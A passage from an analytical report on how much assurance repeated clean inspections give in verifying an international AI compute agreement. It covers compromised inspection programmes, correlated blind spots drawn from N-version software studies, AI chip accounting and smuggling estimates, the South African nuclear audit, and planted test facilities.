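| 5 | 0.58% | 0.76% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 0.056% | 0.34% | 2.8% |
| 20 | below 0.0001% | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 30 | below 0.0001% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 50 | below 0.0001% | 6.9% | 69% |
| 100 | below 0.0001% | 10.0% | 99.8% |

The estimate is lowest after nine clean rounds and then rises. By that stage, a working programme has almost certainly ruled out a facility, so further clean rounds add little evidence about the country, but they make it more likely that the programme is compromised. A working programme would complete twenty rounds without an ambiguous finding only 12% of the time, and fifty rounds only 0.5% of the time, while a compromised one would always do so.

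Making compromise less likely delays the point at which the estimate starts to rise by only a few rounds. If c were 0.1%, the estimate would reach its lowest value after twelve rounds instead of nine, and that value would be 0.05% instead of 0.34%.

### Why the estimate returns to the prior

A compromised programme produces the same clean record whether or not the country has a facility, so the record is no evidence either way. A verifier who was sure of the compromise would have to go back to the original 10%. The estimate in the table averages that 10% and the tiny probability that applies if the programme works, weighted by how likely each case is. After twenty rounds, for example, an 8.5% chance of compromise multiplied by 10% gives the 0.85%. As compromise becomes nearly certain, the average approaches 10% but can't exceed it.

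This assumes that compromise is equally likely with and without a facility. A sensor can break whether or not the country is hiding anything, but a government has more reason to bribe inspectors if it has something for them to find. Gunn and colleagues consider the same complication for their pot. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability of British origin would settle at 80% rather than 50%.

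If the chance of compromise is 5% where a facility exists and 1% where none does, the estimate falls to 1.3% after seven clean rounds, passes the original 10% at the thirty-first and eventually approaches 36%. A long clean record would then be evidence of a hidden facility, because it would suggest that the inspections were compromised, which is more likely where a facility exists. A verifier who worries mainly about bribery and deception should probably use this version, although the five-to-one ratio is as hypothetical as the other figures.

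### When the reversal happens

**An unbroken clean record casts doubt on the inspections only if working inspections sometimes raise ambiguous findings where nothing is hidden.** If f is zero, a working programme in an innocent country also produces an unbroken clean record, so the record never becomes suspicious. The estimate falls to 0.11% and stays there. The blind-spot formula gives this floor, with c in place of b.

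Gunn and colleagues give a cryptographic example of this. Some encryption systems need very large prime numbers, and a standard test catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should cut the chance of accepting a non-prime to 2⁻¹²⁸. But over a month there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a memory error has changed the program so that it accepts everything. This keeps the error rate more than 2⁸⁰ times higher than the target, and repetition stops helping much after about 21 tests. True primes always pass, so confidence that the number is prime levels off but doesn't fall as passes accumulate. The remedy is memory that detects and corrects its own errors, since a faulty program would accept a non-prime however often it ran.

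**The compromise has to persist from round to round.** If each round had a separate 1% chance of failing, each clean result would still multiply the odds by 0.56, and nine would lower the estimate to 0.06%. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, finds that scattered errors have nearly the opposite effect. In that model, witnesses give false reports at an unknown rate below 20%, and a long series of them all report the same common event. The longer the series, the more reliable the witnesses appear, because careless ones would have disagreed by now. A single later report of an uncommon event then has about a 50% chance of being true.

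So if inspectors make only scattered mistakes, a long clean record is evidence that they are reliable, and the verifier should take a lone alarm seriously. The 50% figure doesn't apply to inspections, because Palonen assumes that witnesses are equally likely to err in either direction, while inspectors are probably more likely to miss a hidden site than to imagine one. Mistakes caused by deliberate deception are also unlikely to be scattered. Prosecutors allege that some of the replicas shown to the manufacturer's auditors reappeared before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. If so, changing inspectors would not have given a fresh chance of discovery.

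**The record must count ambiguous findings as not clean.** If inspectors resolve an ambiguity with another visit and then record the round as clean, every innocent country will have a spotless record, and f will appear to be zero to anyone reading the reports.

A Taiwanese indictment from August 2026 describes a worse case, in which nobody resolved the ambiguity. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that a trading firm ordered 130 AI servers and said it would install them in Taiwan. Inspectors found that the site lacked the racks, power and bandwidth to run them. A sales manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office nevertheless reportedly emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, apparently without saying what the inspectors had found, and the sale went through. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China.

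Even when all these conditions hold, the reversal depends on the verifier knowing f fairly well. If f were 1%, the estimate would fall to a minimum of 0.13% after thirteen rounds and rise to only 0.30% after a hundred. After fifty clean rounds, a verifier who had thought 1% and 10% equally likely would have an estimate of 0.35%, compared with 6.9% for one who was sure of the 10%, because the absence of ambiguous findings would mostly suggest to the unsure verifier that such findings were rare. A verifier therefore needs an outside estimate of f, perhaps from the same inspectors' work in other countries, before treating a clean record as suspicious.

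### What resolved anomalies add

Publishing an anomaly that turned out to be innocent can make the rest of the record more credible. Under the definition used here, a compromised programme never raises an anomaly, so a single genuine one rules out compromise. Inspectors may still want to keep quiet about an innocent anomaly, since it embarrasses the host and may look like incompetence.

Twenty clean rounds leave the estimated probability of a hidden facility at 0.85%. After eighteen clean rounds and two anomalies that inspectors traced to, for example, a cryptocurrency mine and a clerical error, the estimate would be about 0.0003%, assuming such resolved anomalies are equally likely with or without a hidden facility. Even if the follow-up visits had settled nothing and each anomaly multiplied the odds of a facility by five, the estimate would be 0.007%, more than a hundred times lower than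 after twenty clean rounds. These two small figures cover only the risk of compromise. Blind spots and unmodelled concealment would keep the true estimate well above them.

Salako and Zhao report a similar result for software in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which examines how to test a safety system when the tests may not be independent. They find that in some circumstances a system that never failed a test deserves less confidence than one that failed a few, and that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can lose more of it as successful tests accumulate. Their method is deliberately pessimistic, so neither finding shows that an ordinary assessor would react this way.

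A captured programme can also invent anomalies. If it reports harmless ones in 10% of rounds, as a working programme would in an innocent country, they no longer help distinguish a captured programme from a working one. The estimate then levels off at the same 0.11% floor as when f is zero. A partly captured programme might also report trivial anomalies honestly and suppress the serious ones. A published anomaly is therefore most informative when outsiders can examine the original evidence, when the host couldn't have predicted it, and when resolving it required the inspectors to look somewhere that mattered. An anomaly in a satellite picture is evidence that the image analysts are doing their job, but only weak evidence that the team on the ground is honest.

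### Telling a compromised programme from a lucky one

A working programme can by luck go twenty rounds without an ambiguous finding, and another clean round won't show whether luck explains the record. The verifier needs a check that a working programme would probably pass and a compromised one would probably fail.

Suppose a working programme passes such a check 95% of the time and a compromised one passes 20% of the time. After twenty clean rounds, a pass would lower the probability of compromise from 8.5% to 1.9% and the probability of a facility from 0.85% to 0.19%. Twenty more clean rounds would instead raise the probability of a facility to 4.3%. A failure would raise the probability of compromise to 60% and the probability of a facility to about 6%, or higher if a facility makes compromise more likely.

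The right check depends on how the programme might have failed. A second team, appointed by someone else, could read the original images and site notes without knowing the first team's verdict. In the Taiwanese case, that would probably have exposed the gap between the site's capacity and the order. It would not have helped with the replica servers, because the photographs and serial numbers would have looked right to the second team too. Inspectors could instead have tried to run a calculation on a random sample of those machines, which a non-working copy can't do. Comparing anomaly rates across countries costs little and needs no access, though a low rate in one country might only mean that it keeps tidier records. A planted test facility can expose a programme that reports clean results whatever is there, as long as nobody who might have compromised the programme knows where the facility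 is.

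## Whether different kinds of inspection fail independently

A verifier whose satellite searches have stopped adding assurance can try a different kind of inspection. A site too small to recognise from above still needs chips and staff, so sales records or a whistleblower might expose it. This is the main reply to the claim that clean results give diminishing assurance, and it is a good one as long as the new method doesn't miss the same facilities as the old one.

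### The six-layer proposal

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually check compliance with an AI agreement using six "largely independent" layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could, if fully developed, verify compliance on its own. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices separate from the chips, one with taps that copy the data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

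The case for independence is that the layers depend on different things. A secret flaw in an AI chip could defeat the chip's own security features without affecting a sensor that the verifier bought from a supplier it trusts. An engineer can report her employer even if both devices fail. The layers can also protect one another, because a government that wants to tamper with chips needs people to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

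Much of this technology works only at declared sites. A tap on a declared cluster records nothing in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore include other mechanisms for undeclared facilities.

| Layer | Evidence about declared sites | Answer to undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Signed records of what each chip computed | Chips that refuse to run forbidden work |
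| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Servers that refuse to run forbidden work, or tracking of chips from the factory |
| Analog sensors | Power use compared with declared work | The same two options |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Reports from staff |
| Interviews | Answers that don't fit together | Answers that don't fit together |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Spying and intercepted messages |

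So of the six layers, only chip locks, chip tracking and people help against hidden facilities. A chip lock disables hidden compute instead of finding it, for instance by slowing a chip down unless the verifier keeps renewing its licence. Baker and colleagues concede that locks are only a partly independent backup to the other layers, because the verifier must first find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with human sources and satellite pictures. Chips already in use are also a problem for tracking. Replacing 4 million of them with secure ones would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

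The three layers that rely on people are all weaker if a project employs a small, carefully vetted staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%, and interviewers and foreign spies would also have fewer people to approach. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce staff numbers, though some people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres.

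Using more methods doesn't necessarily add more kinds of evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists eight mechanisms in its category of covert projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, lie detection and sting operations, and nearly all of them depend on somebody talking or leaving a paper trail.

Some methods that look separate also work in sequence. Baker describes how international nuclear inspectors choose suspect sites partly from tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer. Suppose satellite analysts would flag half of all hidden facilities, and inspectors would recognise 95% of those they visited. If inspectors visit only flagged sites, the combined detection probability is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The visits help confirm suspicions and clear up false alarms, but they can't reveal facilities the analysts missed.

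The claim of independence is also about the future, because Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They also say it is unclear how effective all three personnel layers are. They give plausible defences against every form of evasion they identified, but they don't measure how often two layers would fail together.

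### The covariance between two methods

Let m₁ be the chance that one method misses a particular hidden facility, and m₂ the chance that another method does. Both vary from facility to facility. If the methods succeed or fail separately at any given facility, the chance that both miss it is m₁ × m₂. Averaged over all possible facilities, this becomes

P(both miss | facility exists) = average m₁ × average m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂.

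The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is positive if facilities that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose each of two inspection methods has a 20% blind spot and, with enough rounds, will find every facility outside it. Multiplying their average miss rates gives 4%. With the usual 10% prior that a hidden facility exists, the lowest probability that repeated clean inspections can reach depends on how much the blind spots overlap.

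| Blind spots | Covariance | Share of facilities both methods miss | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | −0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 0 | 4% | 0.44% |
| Half of each overlaps | 0.06 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Identical | 0.16 | 20% | 2.17% |

Adding a second method lowers the floor to about a fifth if its blind spot is independent of the first method's, but doesn't lower it at all if the blind spots are identical. Even if the blind spots half overlap, adding the second method is much better than repeating the first forever.

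Assuming independence becomes more dangerous as the number of methods grows. Six methods with independent 20% blind spots would together miss 0.0064% of facilities, which gives a floor of 0.0007%. If 2% of facilities escape all six, the floor is 0.22%, about 300 times higher. A seventh method would help only if it could find some of that 2%.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers worked out this algebra in the 1980s. Some hoped to make very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the programs' outputs. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, two programs would almost never fail on the same input.

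Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained why separate teams are not enough. Their model gives each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a program picked at random from all those the teams might have written fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the chance that both fail is

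average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never met. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of repeated inspections, in which half of all facilities had a 90% chance of detection and half had 10%.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered programming teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method can then be easy for another, so the covariance between the methods' difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose a second inspection method has a 90% chance of finding the facilities that are hard for the first, and a 10% chance of finding those that are easy for it. Every facility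 then has a 9% chance of escaping both. After two clean results, the probability of a hidden facility is 1.0%, compared with 2.7% for independent methods and 4.4% for two rounds of the same method.

A method with a low average detection rate can therefore be the better choice for a second inspection. For example, a method might find 60% of the facilities that are hard for satellites to detect and none of the easy ones, for an average of 30%. Using it after one satellite round would reduce the chance that a facility escapes detection to 23%, whereas a second satellite round, with an average detection rate of 50%, would reduce it only to 41%.

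In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked their answers against a reference program's.

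Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

By these counts, a single program would fail on about 700 inputs in a million, while both programs in a randomly chosen pair would fail on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than fifty. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 36.

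In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined why separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Some students had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other programs contained logically unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. An inspection programme could fail in this second way if somebody hid a data centre beside an aluminium smelter. An analyst looking at heat and an analyst looking at electricity would make different mistakes, but both would miss the data centre because of the smelter.

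The experiment started a long argument. Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the technique at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students hadn't followed the strict development rules meant to prevent shared mistakes, and that the programs needed more testing. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had tested only the claim that separately written programs fail independently, and had not concluded that writing several versions was useless. One set of student programs can't establish how large the effect is elsewhere, but it does show that nobody should assume independence just because the teams worked apart.

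### From programs to inspections

An inspectorate can easily separate its teams, but they may still miss the same facilities because some are harder to find than others. The clearest source of this shared difficulty is size. A small facility has fewer staff and a weaker physical signature, and it leaves a smaller gap in the chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it also leaves fewer documents. Satellites, whistleblowers and chip accounting are very different techniques, but all three do worse against the same small sites.

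The factor of 36 doesn't transfer to inspections. It could be that large only because the programs rarely failed. If two inspection methods each miss 20% of facilities, at most 20% can be missed by both, which is five times the 4% expected if the methods were independent. The students were also all solving one problem from one specification, whereas a satellite and a whistleblower have little in common, so the covariance between inspection methods could well be smaller.

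Knight and Leveson also drew their inputs at random, whereas a government chooses where to hide its facility. If the blind spots of two inspection methods overlap in only 4% of cases, a government that knows the blind spots can try to build in that 4%, where both methods would miss it. Baker and colleagues similarly say of their whole framework that a violator will go where detection is least likely, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. An average over possible facilities should therefore give the most weight to those a cheater would prefer.

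However, evading one method can make another more likely to succeed. For example, a government that puts a data centre under water may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and Baker and colleagues point out that the company's employees might talk. Building underground, or disguising the data centre as another kind of facility, would probably also cost more and involve more accomplices. In these cases the covariance could be negative, which is best for the verifier. A small site on a military base has the opposite effect, because it is hard to recognise from above and its staff are already used to keeping secrets. The verifier therefore has to estimate the covariance separately for each way of hiding.

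### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Chip accounting compares the number of AI chips produced with the number whose location or owner is known. It doesn't depend on finding a site, because a hidden data centre uses as many chips as a visible one of the same size. The two kinds of evidence therefore have different blind spots, except that both have difficulty with small facilities.

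Of the 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies, leaving 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think more work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, and they treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

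These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which closely matches the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million missing units could mean far fewer missing chips. The total is also growing fast, up from just over 15 million in an earlier Epoch AI release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Accounting is easier because ownership is concentrated. Five American companies control about two-thirds of the capacity, according to Epoch AI, up from about 60% at the start of 2024.

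The 15.7 million have been traced only through estimates. Epoch AI starts from sales estimates and divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' reports and capital spending. For example, it assigns Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales because analysts put its share of Nvidia's revenue near that level. This is a reasonable way to study an industry, but nobody has checked where each chip is. The "Other" category is what remains after subtracting the estimates for named owners, so it includes any errors in those estimates.

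The delay between sale and use can by itself create a large gap between the computing capacity sold and the capacity operating. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. Another 4 million had been sold but were not yet operating, mostly because they were on their way to data centres or waiting for installation. A verifier who subtracted operating capacity from sales would find a gap big enough for 400 hidden facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, even if nobody had cheated.

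A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05% of the total, and a 1% error in the total would be twenty times as large. At this precision, accounts that appear to balance are good evidence against a hidden cluster of several million H100-equivalents but almost no evidence against one of 10,000.

Smuggling makes the accounts less reliable because a smuggled chip is usually counted in the production total but assigned to the wrong owner, such as a company in Southeast Asia that bought it and shipped it on. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese category, so many of them are probably among the 3.36 million. Epoch separately gives a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a fifth of that group.

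*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy modest numbers from resellers and through front cloud companies that order in bulk, basing the inputs on reported cases where they could. They also found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

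CNAS estimated the number of chips smuggled in a single year, while Epoch estimated computing capacity over several, so their medians don't conflict. But CNAS extrapolated from known cases, so its estimate could be too low if the best smugglers avoid attention. If the CNAS median is right, smugglers moved enough chips in one year to fill about fourteen facilities of 10,000 chips each.

An inspectorate with access to serial numbers could do far better than either estimate. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. If 10,000 chips out of 20.2 million were in a hidden facility, a random sample of about 6,050 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Each new sample would be a nearly independent test, because a hidden chip left out of one sample is just as likely to be drawn in the next. Few other forms of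 inspection come so close to the ideal case, in which every clean result at least halves the odds that a hidden facility exists.

Sampling only works if inspectors notice when a chip isn't where it should be. The replica servers that American prosecutors described would pass a check of labels, so inspectors would have to run a calculation on the sampled chips. They would also have to explain each innocent loss. If companies had lost or scrapped one chip in a thousand without recording it, the sample would contain about six of those. The list of serial numbers also has to be complete. Koopmanschap and Barten think it could be for new chips, since a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, but reconstructing the history of chips already sold would be harder.

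### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn. It had run a uranium enrichment plant for years without international inspection. Inspectors could measure the material in the declared stores, but no number of visits to those stores could show that the declaration was complete.

Inspectors also checked South Africa's declaration against the enrichment plant's records, as described in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* by Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos (1995), who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency. They used old operating and accounting records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, then compared the result with the declared amount. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235, the isotope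 used in bombs. After studying the records in more detail, the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The audit had not exposed this because the uranium from the weapons was already back in the declared stock. Inspectors then examined the weapons programme's records and found no indication that any nuclear material was missing. Accounting gave good evidence about how much uranium existed, but much less about what South Africa had once done with it. Finding a complete set of chips in declared buildings is likewise no evidence that nobody used them for a forbidden training run last year.

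The case is also favourable because the government had decided to disarm and wanted others to believe it. It opened its records and let inspectors talk to the staff. A government with something to hide could forge its records, but forgery is harder when separate records have to agree. At an enrichment plant, for example, the uranium recorded going in must match the enriched and depleted uranium recorded coming out. Chip production offers similar checks. Frontier chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and advanced packaging, which one Taiwanese company dominates. An auditor could compare a factory's reported output with its suppliers' sales, so a forger would need help from several firms, some of them abroad.

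Uranium is harder to count than chips in one respect, because some of it sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, whereas chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers. But the inspectors in South Africa had to reconcile the output of one small industry, while an AI inspectorate would have to track millions of chips through a worldwide market.

### Test facilities planted for inspectors to find

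A verifier can't tell from expert judgment or a run of clean results how often two inspection methods would miss the same facilities. It could get direct evidence by having someone set up test facilities in secret and seeing which methods find them.

Suppose inspectors find all of 300 planted facilities, each in a single round. If their method missed 1% of such facilities, it would find all 300 only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of the time. The verifier can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate, and so the blind spot, is below 1%. With a 10% prior, a 1% blind spot gives a floor of 0.11%. Finding 30 out of 30 would only show, with the same confidence, that the miss rate is below about 9.5%.

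The trial gives more information if two methods search for the same 300 facilities. If each has a 20% blind spot, each will miss about 60. The number missed by both will be about 12 if the blind spots are independent, 30 if half of each overlaps, and 60 if they coincide. These numbers are far enough apart that chance would rarely make one case look like another, so the verifier could estimate the covariance from the number missed by both.

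At $30,000 a chip, a full-size test facility with 10,000 H100s would need $300 million of chips, and 300 such facilities built at the same time would need $90 billion. The verifier could instead use electric heaters to imitate the heat and power demand of a data centre. That would test infrared images and electricity monitoring, but to test chip accounting, somebody would have to divert real chips or falsify their records. A whistleblower programme would also be difficult to test, because the staff would have to believe they were working on a real violation.

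The 300 facilities must be representative as well as numerous. If they were 30 copies each of ten designs, and a method always found or always missed a given design, the trial would amount to ten tests. Finding all ten designs would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The designs should also favour the sites that a cheater would choose. To encourage this, the organisers could let outside teams design the facilities and pay them a bonus for every site that stays hidden.

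Even then, the bound covers only the concealment methods that the teams used. A perfect result with 300 facilities on land is no evidence about one on the seabed. If the verifier also keeps the earlier 5% reserve for unmodelled concealment, a 1% blind spot among the methods tested gives a floor of 0.66%. A larger trial of the same designs could lower that only slightly, to 0.55% at best.

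## How much probability can remain after many clean inspections

A hidden facility can escape every inspection because its owner conceals it in a way nobody has modelled (probability u) or, if not, because it lies in a blind spot (probability b). The undetectable share, s = u + (1 − u)b, is the chance that a hidden facility, if there is one, would escape however often inspectors returned. If the inspectors are honest and no project starts later, the probability that a hidden facility exists after a very long clean record depends only on s and the prior.

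| Prior | Floor if s is 1% | Floor if s is 5% | Floor if s is 20% | Largest s that allows a floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% | any |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.55% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 0.43% | 2.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0.99% | 4.8% | 16.7% | 1.0% |

The table omits the number of inspections because, after enough clean rounds, further ones barely change the result. Each clean round lowers the probability that a detectable facility exists, until it is close to zero. The odds of a hidden facility are then close to the prior odds multiplied by s, the undetectable share. With a 50% prior (odds of 1 to 1) and an undetectable share of 20%, those odds are 1 to 5.

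If some facilities are undetectable, the prior still matters after many clean inspections. Suppose one government starts with a 1% probability that a hidden facility exists, and a more suspicious one starts with 50%. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of detecting any facility, ten clean results would lower those probabilities to 0.001% and 0.1%, which both governments would probably accept. If 20% of possible facilities are undetectable and the rest have the same 50% chance of detection, the probabilities fall only to 0.2% and 16.7%, and a hundred more clean inspections would leave them almost unchanged.

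The values of p and s in the table are illustrative. The last column may be the most useful for planning, because it shows how good the methods have to be. A government that starts at 50% and wants to reach 1% needs inspections that could eventually find 99% of all possible hidden facilities, including those concealed in ways it hasn't thought of.

### When repetition stops paying

After n clean rounds, the remaining odds have a findable part, proportional to (1 − s)(1 − d₁)ⁿ, and an undetectable part, proportional to s. As before, d₁ is the chance that a round finds a facility outside the undetectable share. The undetectable part is the larger once

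n > log((1 − s)/s) / log(1/(1 − d₁)).

In the earlier example with a 20% blind spot, d₁ is 62.5% and the right-hand side is 1.4, so the undetectable part is larger from the second round on. It makes up 40% of the remaining probability after one clean round, 64% after two and 83% after three. If the first round's chance of success stays at 50%, an undetectable share of 5% would become the larger part after four rounds, and a share of 1% after seven. The prior doesn't affect this, because it multiplies both parts equally.

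At that point the verifier can also calculate the most that further rounds could lower the estimate. With a 10% prior, the estimate is 2.6% after three clean rounds and the floor is 2.2%, so unlimited further rounds would lower the estimate by less than half a percentage point. A new method that could find half of the facilities the current inspections can't detect would lower the floor to 1.1%.

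Whether another round is worth its cost depends on the value of finding a facility. In the same example, the third round has a 1 in 132 chance of finding one, the fifth 1 in 932, the sixth about 1 in 2,500 and the eleventh 1 in 335,000. If finding a facility is worth 1,000 times the cost of a round, the verifier should stop after the fifth. This calculation covers only a facility that already exists, and repeated inspections can still be worth their cost if they catch or deter projects that start later.

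### Why the record can't reveal the undetectable share

A country with no hidden facility and a country with an undetectable one both pass every inspection, so the verifier cannot learn s from clean results, however many there are.

Finding some hidden facilities would not by itself tell the verifier how likely it is that others remain. Suppose inspectors searched 1,000 similar countries until they stopped finding anything new, and found hidden facilities in 80 of them. The discovery rate settles at p(1 − s), so the verifier would know that this product is about 8%. Many combinations of p and s give 8%, and they imply very different probabilities that a facility remains hidden in each of the other 920 countries.

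| Prior | Undetectable share | Chance that a clean country has a facility |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 16% | 50% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 80% | 34.8% |

Statisticians call p and s non-identifiable here, because even unlimited data would determine only their product. An analyst who treats the 80 discoveries as the full number of hidden facilities is assuming the values in the first row, perhaps without realizing it.

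The pace of discovery carries some information. If most of the 80 facilities turned up in the first two rounds, the inspectors are good at finding facilities that their methods can detect. Occasional discoveries in later rounds would suggest that some facilities are better hidden than others and that more remain to be found. But the record contains no evidence about facilities that no round could find.

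### A worst-case bound from software testing

Since the record can't supply s, a cautious verifier might fall back on the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao use for safety software. Their assessor wants to know whether the software's failure rate, the chance that it fails on any one occasion when it has to act, is below a target. The assessor has to state:

- a probability distribution over possible failure rates, before any testing
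- the chance, φ₁, that tests are negatively correlated, so that one failure makes another less likely on the next test
- the chance, φ₂, that they are positively correlated, so that one failure makes another more likely.

The confidence in the target that this distribution implies must also lie between φ₁ and 1 − φ₂. The assessor doesn't have to state which failure rates go with which kind of correlation. Salako and Zhao work out the most damaging combination, which puts all of φ₂ on software that misses the target. For that software, they assume that the tests repeat one another completely, so passing the first means passing them all. The lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs is then

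1/(1 + Q),

where Q compares two ways of passing n tests. Its numerator is the probability of passing them all while missing the target, and its denominator is the probability of passing them all while meeting it, both calculated for this worst case.

Salako and Zhao take the target in their example from the hard-wired backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which was allowed one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, a standard calculation requires about 46,000 passes in a row for 99% confidence that a system meets this target. Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors whose average estimate of the failure rate equals the target, but who start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets it. Each assigns a 5% probability to each kind of correlation.

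For all three assessors, the worst-case confidence at first stays close to the figure for independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero as passes accumulate. For the assessor who starts at 63%, it is about 83% after 22,000 passes and 65% after 100,000. Assuming independence would give 96% and 99.998%. The possibility of positive correlation accounts for all of the lost confidence, since changing φ₁ makes no visible difference.

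Confidence falls because these assessors give zero probability to perfect software. If every possible system sometimes fails, a long enough series of independent tests will produce a failure. The only good explanation for an endless run of passes is then that the tests repeat one another.

The comparison with inspections fails here because a country with no hidden facility corresponds to perfect software, and the verifier in the running example gives that a 90% chance from the start. Suppose the verifier also gives a 5% chance to the worst case, in which a facility exists and every round merely repeats the first. The first clean round eliminates half of that 5%, and later rounds eliminate none of the rest. After many clean rounds, the probability of a hidden facility settles at 0.025/0.925, or 2.7%. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results that similarly show the worst-case figures agreeing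 much better with those that assume independence when the software might have no faults. Their follow-up study lets the assessor state some confidence in that possibility.

Two other assumptions make the model too optimistic for a verifier. It assumes that the failure rate stays the same from test to test, whereas a government can change its project between inspections. It also assumes that test cases arrive at random, but a government can choose its site with inspections in mind.

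### How large a facility could stay hidden

So far s has been a single number, but it varies with the size of the facility, and the size that matters depends on the agreement's limit. The next table shows how long a facility would need to reach the strictest and loosest limits in the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and how detectable they think the facility is. It assumes, as before, that each H100-equivalent sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

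| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | Koopmanschap and Barten's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 790 years | Nothing distinctive on the outside |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly detectable unless deliberately hidden |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

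Under the loosest limit, a verifier mainly needs to find sites of around 100,000 H100-equivalents, and s for those may be low. Under the strictest limit, the hardware in one shipping container is enough to break the agreement in less than a year. If s were 1% for the large sites and 80% for the containers, a 10% prior would give a floor of 0.11% for the large sites and 8.2% for the containers. The prior should probably also be higher for containers, because far more people could afford one.

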